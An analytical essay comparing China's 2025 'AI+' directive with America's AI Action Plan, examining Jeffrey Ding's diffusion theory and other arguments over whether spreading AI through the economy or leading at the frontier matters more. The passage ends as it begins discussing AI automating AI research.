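# China's AI+ Strategy and America's AI Action Plan: Spreading AI Through the Economy or Leading at the Frontier

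## The two plans and what each says

In the summer of 2025, the United States and China each published a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan) on July 23. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a directive on its "AI+" initiative (the AI+ Opinions) on August 26. "Opinions" is a common Chinese name for a policy directive.

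Analysts often reduce the two plans to a single contrast. In this reading, Washington wants American companies to lead in building frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, while Beijing wants diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, households and government. Much of the argument over which priority is wiser concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. People define AGI differently and disagree about how much a country would gain by building it first.

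The two texts only partly support this contrast, and one figure commentators like to quote, AI in "90% of the economy", comes from a misreading.

### The AI+ Opinions

The State Council released *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), Document No. 11 of that year, on August 26, though the document is dated August 21. Secondary accounts give different release dates. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives August 21, while *China's New AI Plan*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article comparing the Chinese and American texts, gives August 28. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), a notice on the Chinese government's English website, gives the day as "Tuesday", which was August 26.

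The AI+ slogan predates the plan. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces it to the 2024 Government Work Report. The paper adds that Chinese policy now defines AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, has uses in many industries and keeps improving. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates the launch to an economic conference of the leadership in December 2024. The name alludes to Internet+, a campaign of the mid-2010s to bring the internet into traditional industries. According to Singer, AI+ was mostly a rallying signal until August 2025.

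The Opinions, issued as Document No. 11, are a non-legislative document. Chinese legislation consists of laws from the National People's Congress, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments. As Horsley explains in *China’s central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, officials also issue a vast number of non-legislative documents, which bypass the procedure for making laws but still count as generally binding. The Opinions create no penalties or licences, and a company breaks no rule by not using AI. They take effect through the chain of command, and are addressed to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level municipalities, and to every ministry and commission under the State Council. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates these bodies.

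The State Council does not specify which activities anyone has to undertake and gives regions leeway to follow their own conditions, according to the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Australia. ChinaTalk reports that ambitious officials at each lower level usually then study the wording for hints of what Beijing will favour and write their own programmes. This process has already begun, with eight central bodies led by the industry ministry (MIIT) drawing up a directive for manufacturing in December 2025, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), and posting it in January. The western city of Chongqing also issued a plan in December, whose numbers are discussed below.

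Singer says the method worked for Internet+. The central government signals demand, local governments and private capital fill in the gaps, and many projects fail but some succeed. Singer doubts it will work again. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the second-quarter total of $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade.

The State Council wants AI in six fields:

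| Field | Examples of what the State Council calls for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, AI in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, new research methods in philosophy and the social sciences |
| Industry | AI in design, pilot testing, production and operations; companies built around AI from the start; smart farm machinery and plant breeding; AI agents in finance, law and logistics |
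| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, wearables, digital assistants, companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, elder care and childcare, AI skills training |
| Governance | City management, government services, public tendering, disaster warning, public security, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for poorer countries in building AI capacity, global rules with the United Nations at the centre |

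Eight supporting measures follow, numbered 7 to 14. They cover model capabilities, data, compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models), conditions for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and regulation, and security. Some are quite concrete. For example, officials are to set up national pilot bases for AI applications, and universities should consider giving students course credit for open-source work. The text is vague about money. It mentions "patient capital", fiscal support and government procurement but gives no sums.

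Security comes last in the State Council's plan, which names opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms as risks and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Risk has a modest place in such a broad document, and this seems to reflect the drafters' view. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft it, said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that the consensus had been that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

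### What the 70% and 90% refer to

The State Council set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. By 2027, China should achieve "broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields, and the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%. By 2030, that rate should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. The 2035 goal, which has no percentage, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, in support of the older national goal of "socialist modernization".

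So the percentages apply to the take-up of certain products. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses the same term for both years (应用普及率, roughly how widespread use has become), although the English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. "Smart devices" in this document include connected vehicles, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The Chinese sentence adds 等 ("and so on") after these two examples, so the list is open-ended.

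The State Council wants AI throughout the economy, but it set no target for the share of the economy that should use it. Singer's headline nonetheless has China putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, and the article itself refers to applications across "90 percent of wide swaths" of it. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), published in a Chinese state newspaper, also paraphrases loosely, giving 70% adoption of AI applications in the six priority areas. ChinaTalk has "70% of the country". Each version counts something different. A share of the economy would be a share of output, or perhaps of firms or industries. But if nine in ten Chinese adults owned a phone with a built-in assistant, officials could plausibly report great progress towards the 2030 goal, even if the country's hospitals and steelworks had changed very little.

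As USSC notes, it also did not explain how to calculate the rate. ChinaTalk calls the goals "more symbolic than rigorous" because they lack objective metrics. The text does not specify whether the base is people, households, companies or devices, or whether a phone counts if its owner never opens the assistant. Local governments are competing on the figure anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's December 2025 plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), calls for the rate to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80% in 2027. The city government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), repeats the 90% target for 2030. It also sets a more clearly defined goal of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan.

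### The Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan began with Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, in which President Trump gave officials 180 days to write it. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the plan was written by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office; David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They drew on more than 10,000 responses to a public consultation.

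The plan contains over 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America. Almost all are recommendations, and most name a lead agency, such as the Department of Commerce or the Department of Labor. The law firm Lowenstein stresses that the plan is "not self-executing", so agencies must act before the recommendations take effect. CSET adds that the proposals use only tools the federal government already has. On the day the plan was released, however, Trump signed three executive orders that put parts of it into effect. They cover permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and what the administration calls "woke AI" in federal procurement.

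ChinaTalk's comparison of the two plans as policy instruments seems fair. The American plan gives far more detail on which bureaucratic process should produce which result. The Chinese directive is vaguer, but Chinese officials are more willing to carry theirs out because their careers depend on showing commitment to it. ChinaTalk also notes that Chinese campaigns of this kind have produced disasters as well as successes.

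The stated aim of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is dominance. It opens with a quotation from Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", compares the contest to the space race and ends its introduction with a "roadmap to victory". The reason it gives for wanting to win is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, models, applications and customers, so a country could have the best model without having the largest ecosystem.

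The recommendations fall under three pillars. The first and longest, on innovation, would remove federal rules that slow AI down and steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules of their own. It also covers open models, adoption, workers, science and the armed forces. The second, on infrastructure, calls for faster permits for data centres and chip factories, federal land to build on, a larger power grid and more electricians. The third covers diplomacy and security. The White House wants to sell American AI to allies and tighten export controls, its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also wants officials to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

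### The texts side by side

Adoption is a central theme of both plans, which doesn't fit the popular contrast between them. The White House opens its first pillar by saying that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and also lead in applying them. It identifies the bottleneck as "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a lack of models or tools. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test AI products quickly under a regulator's supervision, and wants every federal employee who could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one. It sets no adoption target for the country as a whole, but it does propose measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and farming, which the State Council does not ask for. ChinaTalk finds the American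 measures more cautious than the Chinese push to try AI everywhere and see what results.

Both plans cover basic research into models only briefly. The State Council's measure 7 supports theoretical work, exploration of several technical paths, new model architectures and more efficient training. The American plan's section on advancing the science of AI recommends only one action, which is to prioritise research that could discover "new and transformative paradigms". A neighbouring section proposes a defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems.

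The Action Plan does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) in its introduction or in the full text of its three pillars, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) criticised the plan for touching on model evaluation without engaging with the problem of governing AGI. The AI+ Opinions do not mention AGI either, although a March 2026 draft of China's Five-Year Plan does, as Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reported. It would be a mistake to read too much into the American omission, because private companies build America's frontier models and the Action Plan treats the government's job as clearing the way for them.

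America's AI Action Plan reads most like a frontier strategy when it deals with compute. It devotes one pillar to data centres and the power to run them, and says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid. Other sections propose keeping compute from rivals, for instance through location checks on advanced chips and new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The State Council treats compute as one of eight measures. It wants breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and a national network that matches supply with demand, including through "East-West Compute Transfer", a scheme to build data centres in western China, where land and power are cheap. Its chief concern in that passage is making computing power affordable and available to everyone, and it does not mention American export controls.

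The two plans differ much less on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The White House sees "geostrategic value" in them and wants leading open models "founded on American values". It lets developers choose between open and closed release and concentrates on getting computing power to start-ups and academics. The State Council plans to build open-source communities with international influence and reward contributors at universities. The American interest was partly a reaction to Chinese models. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the Action Plan by researchers at a Washington think tank, Caleb Withers judged that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

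Both governments promise that workers will benefit from AI. The White House says AI will complement American workers, not replace them, and proposes a research hub on AI and the labour market, rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs, and apprenticeships in the building trades that data centres need. Sam Howell of CNAS sees a shift from the Biden administration's focus on training people to build advanced models towards training people to use them. The State Council wants AI agents used in dangerous jobs and jobs that employers cannot fill, along with assessments of employment risk and investment in areas that create work. ChinaTalk nonetheless considers the Chinese plan more aggressive about replacing labour. It cites a passage on "unmanned" services but relies more on history, recalling that state firms laid off 34 million workers between 1995 and 2001 when Beijing wanted to restructure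 them.

The plans differ most on the military. The Action Plan's section on AI adoption in the Department of Defense proposes a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, automation of routine work, and agreements giving the armed forces priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Another section proposes data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. The AI+ Opinions contain nothing on defence. ChinaTalk counted the phrase "national security" 24 times in the American text and once in the Chinese, where it appears in a passage on public safety and policing.

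The American total appears to include headings and names of offices such as the National Security Council, but the difference is large even without them. That difference does not by itself show what either government intends. A national security adviser signed the American plan, while the Chinese plan is a directive to civilian ministries and provinces. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not to the State Council, and ChinaTalk itself considers it almost certain that the Chinese military has plans for AI.

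The White House divides other countries into allies, which should buy the American "full AI technology stack" from chips to applications, and adversaries, which should get neither advanced chips nor the means to make them. Allies that supply adversaries with what Washington withholds could face tariffs. This part of the Action Plan uses the word "diffusion" for the spread of American technology abroad. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw a tension in the approach, because talk of dominance will not reassure governments that already worry about depending on American cloud companies. The State Council names no rival. It describes AI as an international public good, offers help to the Global South, and gives the United Nations the main role in global governance.

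China covers that last theme in a separate document, which is easy to confuse with the AI+ Opinions. On July 26, 2025, three days after America's Action Plan came out, China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The Shanghai plan is addressed to the rest of the world and proposes 13 actions on matters such as safety, open source and development. It gives no orders to Chinese ministries or provinces. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the American plan with this Shanghai text, not with the State Council's directive. It finds that the two governments are converging, as both want faster adoption at home, more exports and open-source models, and control of risks without slowing development. The point about adoption also applies to the AI+ Opinions, since the Shanghai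 plan itself invokes "AI Plus".

### Where analysts part

Not everyone sees the two countries as converging. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, contrasts China's focus on particular sectors, which observers often praise as pragmatic, with an America that is "pouring billions into the quest for superintelligence". Part of the disagreement is over whether to look at governments or companies. Just Security compares what governments have written, whereas most of the billions come from companies. Whether the US government itself puts the frontier first therefore depends on what it has done since July 2025 as well as on the plan's text.

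Analysts also disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI. Some take its absence from the AI+ Opinions as a sign that Beijing is not, while others look to speeches, later plans and the ambitions of Chinese laboratories. A shortage of advanced chips could also push the government towards diffusion, whatever it would prefer. Forecasts of the plan's results differ too. Singer expects most AI+ projects to stall before they work reliably, because too few investors are willing to wait. ChinaTalk argues that the targets, even if symbolic, will push officials to act.

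The two plans reflect a dispute over whether a country gains more from having the best models or from using good ones as widely as possible, and over how much the answer changes if AGI is near. The dispute bears on the danger of a race, because Washington has less reason to hurry against a rival that only wants to use AI in its factories than against one that hopes to reach AGI first.

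## The case that spreading AI through the economy matters most

The best-known argument for putting diffusion first comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies how past industrial revolutions changed which country had the leading economy. He concludes that the country that spread a major new technology most widely through its industries came out ahead, even when rivals had made as many or more of the breakthroughs.

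Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he came to this theory while studying the historical cases for lessons about competition over AI, and that the evidence pointed away from the standard account. The book has since drawn attention from Microsoft and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

### From invention to productivity

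Ding's theory separates general-purpose technologies from inventions that matter mainly in one part of the economy. The steam engine, electricity and the computer changed work in nearly every industry, while electric cars are used only for transport. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview with an American think tank, Ding suggests testing for this difference by comparing how two technologies affect each other. Advances in AI will transform the electric car industry, but not the other way around.

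When a general-purpose technology first appears, it does little for productivity, the output an economy gets from an hour's work. Inventors have to improve it and develop supporting technologies, as they did with steam turbines for electricity. Firms in each industry then have to find uses for it, train people and reorganise their work. Each firm's gain may be modest, but as thousands of firms in different industries do this, growth picks up across the economy, and a country where this happens sooner and more widely than in others pulls ahead.

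The electrification of factories shows why this takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When owners first switched to electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained very little. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the factory floor to suit. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview, Ding says the boost to American productivity came four decades after the first electric dynamo.

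He expects AI to take decades too. An insurance company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is roughly where the factory owner was after swapping one engine for another.

This argument assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology. Ding thinks it is, partly because patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of technical fields than patents that cite biotechnology patents. This suggests that more kinds of inventors are building on machine learning. He admits that forecasts about general-purpose technologies often fail. About twenty years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy, but it has not.

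### Ordinary engineers and leading industries

Scholars before Ding mostly explained the rise of great powers through leading sectors, the newest and fastest-growing industries of their time. In that account, a country that makes the key breakthroughs in, say, cotton textiles or chemicals earns exceptional profits until its rivals learn to copy it, and it uses that period to pull ahead. Much of today's worry about who has the best AI companies follows the same reasoning. Ding disagrees with it on four points:

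| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology matters most | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Late, after decades of spread |
| What gives a country its advantage | Innovating first and keeping rivals out | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| Where the growth comes from | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| What education should provide | Top experts in the leading industry | A large number of competent engineers |

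The last row is the most practical. In the book's words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". A few brilliant inventors can produce a breakthrough, but every firm that adopts it needs someone who can make it work there. Engineering as a discipline turns the experience of early users into standard methods that people of ordinary ability can learn. Ding's example is a published procedure for fine-tuning a large language model, which is further training to suit a text-generating system to a particular industry. A firm with such a procedure doesn't need a leading researcher.

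Ding concedes in the EIG interview that AI may also require other skills. If people mostly use AI by giving instructions to agents, clear communication could matter as much as engineering. If agents take over most of the programming, the number of engineers in a country would be a poorer guide to how quickly its firms can adopt AI.

A second reason to care about adoption is that ideas cross borders. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that attributes 93% of total factor productivity growth (growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) in the rich countries of the OECD to knowledge from abroad. The figure may overstate how much the United States borrows, because most OECD members are far smaller. But it supports the general point that a country can grow rich on inventions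 from elsewhere if it is good at absorbing them.

Ding also cites a study which found that measures of how actively people spread information about new products and processes tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending or the number of patents did. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book in the IMF's magazine, concludes that because no country can monopolise AI, governments should invest in the education and other systems that spread it, and worry less about leading in innovation.

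### Three industrial revolutions

The book's evidence comes from three periods in which one country threatened to overtake another, or did.

Ding uses the first Industrial Revolution to show that invention alone does not explain why Britain became the leading economy. Britain had more people with a basic grasp of applied mechanics, who could build, adapt and repair machines. Great British inventors such as James Watt, who improved the steam engine, usually get the credit. But Ding draws on newer work by economic historians, who found that Britain had no real advantage in such inventors because France was producing many of the major breakthroughs too.

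The second Industrial Revolution, which Ding dates from 1870 to 1913, is harder to explain with the leading-sector account. Germany led in chemistry, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for doctorates. Yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because America trained a broader base of mechanical engineers, who spread new methods from industry to industry. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, a newsletter article that draws on the book, adds that America also produced more chemical engineers than Germany, and so could put European discoveries to use.

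The third case is Japan, which many people expected to become the largest economy but which never did. Japan had once been only about 30% as productive as the United States, and at one point it narrowed the gap to 5%. In the 1980s and 1990s its companies led the world in consumer electronics and semiconductor components, and for a while in cars. But its service industries lagged, and it fell behind the United States in using computers across the economy.

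Ding puts this down partly to universities. American universities could set their own courses to suit local needs, and they trained large numbers of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software engineering curriculum nationally and build up a few centres of excellence. Ding sees something similar in China's attempt to introduce an AI major across its university system. He also compares China's success in electric cars to Japan's in electronics, since a country can lead the world in several industries and still have low productivity overall.

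These cases are stronger evidence against the leading-sector account than for Ding's own. They show fairly clearly that a lead in invention or in fashionable industries has not been enough. They are less clear on whether engineering education made the difference, because the United States, which won two of the three contests, also had a huge home market, abundant resources and a steady supply of immigrants. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

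### The diffusion deficit

Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for a state that is strong at innovation but weak at spreading technology. His main example is the Soviet Union, whose technological strength Western observers overestimated after the Second World War because they judged it by its scientific breakthroughs. In his testimony, Ding argued that Americans were making the same mistake about China, counting research papers, patents and start-ups while paying little attention to how many ordinary Chinese firms used digital technology.

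The two abilities usually go together. A country that pioneers a technology gets a head start in using it, and foreigners may struggle to acquire the practical know-how that its inventors never wrote down. The concept is useful mainly when a country is stronger in one ability than the other. This includes latecomers, which sometimes adopt a technology faster than the country that invented it.

Ding recommended modest policies to the senators. He wanted more support for community colleges that train AI workers, as well as applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. He also advised the senators to stay calm, and proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, to give lawmakers more balanced comparisons with China.

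Ding limited his argument to economic competition, meaning a state's ability to use new technology to grow faster than its rivals over a long period. For military power, prestige or control of supply chains, he told the committee, it may be right to look first at who innovates. Even there he saw some role for diffusion, because an army that fields a new weapon first may take much longer to equip all its units with it.

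### A marathon or a sprint

Two months after the Action Plan came out, Ding applied the theory more directly to the contest with China in a RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). The paper argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. According to Ding, national security officials picture a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. He proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" instead and devotes most of the paper to a national strategy for it.

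Ding explained the difference between the sprint and the marathon in his South China Morning Post interview early in 2026. People who believe in the sprint expect the winner to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Ding quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on AGI with "God-like powers". The marathon lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line. Success depends on whether a country can get what its leading labs have made into small and medium-sized businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where Ding grew up.

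Ding calls the spread of AI through the economy the most important part of the competition between the two countries, a broader claim than the one he made to the Senate. His historical cases are evidence about long-run economic growth, which he says matters beyond economics because countries have needed it to sustain their military strength and political influence. To rank diffusion above everything else, he also has to judge that no lab will soon build an AI powerful enough to decide the competition by itself, and none of the technologies in his cases was that powerful.

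He credits the Action Plan with identifying slow adoption as the bottleneck. But he compares its remedies to treating a sprained ankle "while the patient is bleeding out", because he thinks the Trump administration has done far more to damage America's long-run capacity for diffusion than to help it. In his theory, that capacity depends heavily on universities, trade and contact with foreign research, so an administration could weaken it through policies that have nothing to do with AI.

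### Others who make the case

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, argued for diffusion almost two years before either plan existed. CNAS dates their Noema magazine essay, *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, to September 19, 2023, the day of Ding's Senate testimony. Like Ding, they hold that the nations that spread new technologies best have grown faster over time than those that innovated first.

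They also argue that the West will not be able to keep its lead at the frontier. Researchers publish much of their work openly. Chinese firms can hire top people with salaries in the millions or open laboratories in California, and spies can steal models. If the best models turn out to be open, everybody will have them. Chinese developers also get access to American chips through smuggling and cloud services abroad. Once both sides have similar models, the country that uses them better has the advantage.

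This argument depends on the forecast that America's lead will be short. Schneider wrote in ChinaTalk in 2023 that China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with those of Nvidia, the American market leader. That now looks too optimistic, and even analysts who admire China's approach expect its developers to continue to have less computing power. If the American lead lasts for years, the case for diffusion has to rest on the slow spread of general-purpose technologies, as Ding's does.

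Schneider and Mittelsteadt focused more than Ding did on what stops organisations from using technology they already have. They wanted Washington to map all the laws that apply to AI, so that firms would know which ones they had to follow and Congress could spot rules that overlap or contradict each other. They expected established companies to lobby for protection and voters to resist change. They also blamed the culture of government offices, where senior officials write rigid requirements that the people building the software cannot change when they prove unworkable.

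Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, published *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* in the New York Times on August 19, 2025, a week before the State Council released the AI+ Opinions. They begin by noting that it is uncertain when anyone will achieve AGI. In the passage that the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduces, they worry that pursuing AGI is alienating the public and causing companies to pass up uses for existing technology. They warn that the United States could fall behind China, which they consider far less concerned with surpassing human intelligence.

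Jack Shanahan made a similar argument in Foreign Policy. His background gives it some weight, because he was the founding director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and oversaw its early efforts to deploy AI, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). CSET, which discusses his article together with Schmidt and Xu's, says both complain that American companies have concentrated on large language models as the route to AGI and so have neglected practical applications and other approaches to AI.

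CSET agrees with that criticism but thinks both articles misjudge China, which in its view is pursuing AGI as well as applications. If CSET is right, the comparison with China is weaker, but the criticism of the American approach still holds, because a country can neglect useful applications whatever its rival is doing.

Public opinion comes up repeatedly in these arguments. Schmidt and Xu fear that talk of superhuman machines puts people off, and Schneider and Mittelsteadt wanted developers to be open about training data and intended uses. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further and treats trust and safety as necessary for using AI at scale. A company can build a frontier model without most people's approval, but it can't make doctors, teachers or machine operators use it well if they don't want to.

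### Kyle Chan's three races

Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while American companies invest heavily in AGI. He calls the Chinese approach a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future.

Efficiency means getting more out of less computing power. Chinese labs use designs in which only part of a model is active at any moment, or in which the model compares each word with a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. They also store a model's numbers less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Chan says quantisation lets Alibaba halve the memory its Qwen models need without making them perform worse. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may have contributed to some of the Chinese labs' results, but Chan thinks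 it explains only part of them.

Efficiency is also the closest link between Chan's account and Ding's. Small firms that could never pay for a frontier service can afford a model that runs cheaply, perhaps on a phone or on a machine in the workshop. In 2023, Ding thought China still had a large gap to close in making language models cheap enough for such firms.

Chan mostly uses "adoption" to mean the use of Chinese models around the world. Most leading Chinese labs release open-weight models and hope to earn money later from services built around them. Developers from Japan to Africa use these models, and so do some American companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he described as "fast and cheap".

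When Airbnb uses Qwen, Alibaba gains influence and perhaps future customers, but the productivity gain goes to an American company, so such adoption is not quite diffusion in Ding's sense. By Ding's reasoning, free Chinese models could even help the United States if its firms are better at using them. China gains more if users come to depend on Chinese cloud services and standards, which is closer to the export competition the Action Plan describes.

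Physical integration puts AI into cars, phones, glasses and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can order food or book tickets by operating apps on its own. Such phones have had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat, though. Chinese companies are also expanding robotaxi services abroad and racing to mass-produce humanoid robots. Chan thinks this is because these products share many parts and suppliers, and China can manufacture them cheaply in large numbers. He grants that two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, are widely seen as the world leaders in self-driving cars.

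Chan attributes this partly to circumstance. Export controls and smaller budgets left Chinese companies little chance of matching American computing power, so they had good reason to compete in other ways. Government policy, including AI+, pushed them in the same direction. He advises Washington to support open American models and develop standards for AI agents. He also worries that spending on data centres will crowd out other investment and pull the whole American economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI".

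### Who is better at it

People who agree that diffusion matters most disagree about which country is winning. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that the United States was better than China at spreading technology and should be able to keep its lead, and his book reached much the same conclusion about the skills AI requires. Schmidt and Chan see China moving ahead in applying AI. The Stimson Center article suggests China may already be years ahead.

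Ding and Schmidt disagreed about this before the two plans appeared. In his testimony, Ding complained that some studies overstate China's ability to spread AI by counting its computer science graduates without considering how well they were taught. He cited as an example a 2020 paper by Schmidt and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard.

Ding and Chan disagree partly because Ding's figures predate the recent wave of Chinese models and products, while Chan wrote in 2026. They also look at different parts of the economy. Chan's examples are mostly consumer devices, vehicles, robots and downloadable models. Ding never denied that China could do well in areas like these, and in 2023 he named mobile payments and high-speed rail as successes. He was asking about the other firms, which had been slow to adopt cloud computing or industrial software. Someone who accepts his reading of Japan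 could see Chan's humanoid robots as another example of strong industries in an economy with many weak ones.

They also differ over what makes technology spread, and newer figures may not settle that. Ding credits decentralised institutions, especially universities that can adapt without waiting for a ministry. Chan and the Stimson Center give Chinese industrial policy considerable credit. AI+ combines central direction with local discretion. If it succeeds in ordinary service firms and small factories as well as in showcase industries, Ding's view of what the state can do will need revising.

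### A worked example

A weaker AI model that is widely used can save more time than a better one that is used less. Suppose a worker in each of two countries has 100 one-hour tasks. In the first country, an excellent model cuts the time per task by 30%, but the worker uses it on only 20 tasks, which saves 0.30 × 20 = 6 hours, or 6% of the total. In the second country, a weaker model cuts the time per task by only 20%, but the worker uses it on 50 tasks, which saves 0.20 × 50 = 10 hours, or 10%.

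The first country could catch up in two ways. Its workers could use their current model on a third of their tasks instead of a fifth, or its labs could build a model that saves 50% of the time on the same fifth. Advocates of diffusion think governments have neglected the first option.

The comparison rests on the assumption that capability and adoption are independent and change slowly. A better model might be useful for more tasks or take less effort to install, and so spread further without government help. If the excellent model improved enough for workers to use it on 40 tasks, the first country would save 12 hours even if the time saved on each task stayed at 30%. It would also save 12 hours if adoption stayed at 20% and the saving per task quickly doubled to 60%.

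Ding has considered the possibility of very rapid change. In the EIG interview he called it reasonable to think that AI may differ from earlier technologies, because AI systems could help labs build better ones. He still expected change to be messier outside the lab, where people would have to monitor the new systems and firms would have to reorganise around them.

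## The case that leading at the frontier matters most

Ding's history is a good guide to AI only if AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies. People who put the frontier first have several reasons to think it won't. AI could take over the work of improving AI, which would make a short lead grow. A large lead could give one country military and scientific power that no rival can match. Better models could be easier to adopt, and a lead could give the leading country time for safety work and influence over the rules. Someone could accept the last of these claims and reject the first, so each needs its own evidence.

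### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, combines all of these arguments. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects "transformative AI", something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", to arrive by 2028. The paper describes two versions of that year.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened export controls and made it much harder for Chinese labs to copy American models through distillation. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington has done little, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. AI+ has worked, so China gets more out of slightly weaker models in both its economy and its armed forces, and it sells cheap AI to much of the world.

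Anthropic lists four fronts of competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the transition. It concedes that a country with somewhat worse models could come out ahead by using them better. It still ranks intelligence first, because it expects new capabilities to change the balance between countries most and to drive adoption as well. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line.

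Most of the paper's conclusions depend on three assumptions. The first is that transformative AI will arrive by about 2028. The second is that compute is the decisive input, because a lab with more of it can run more experiments and so find better methods too. The third is that governments can put new capabilities to military use within weeks.

In its paper, Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes that give Chinese labs access to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation without permission is illegal, and it wants American labs to share information about it. It also supports the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI. Anthropic says democracies should adopt AI faster at home, but none of its three recommendations deals with that. The company would gain commercially from restrictions on its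 Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

### When AI does the research

AI labs make progress by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI does more of this work, a better model produces more research, which leads to an even better model.

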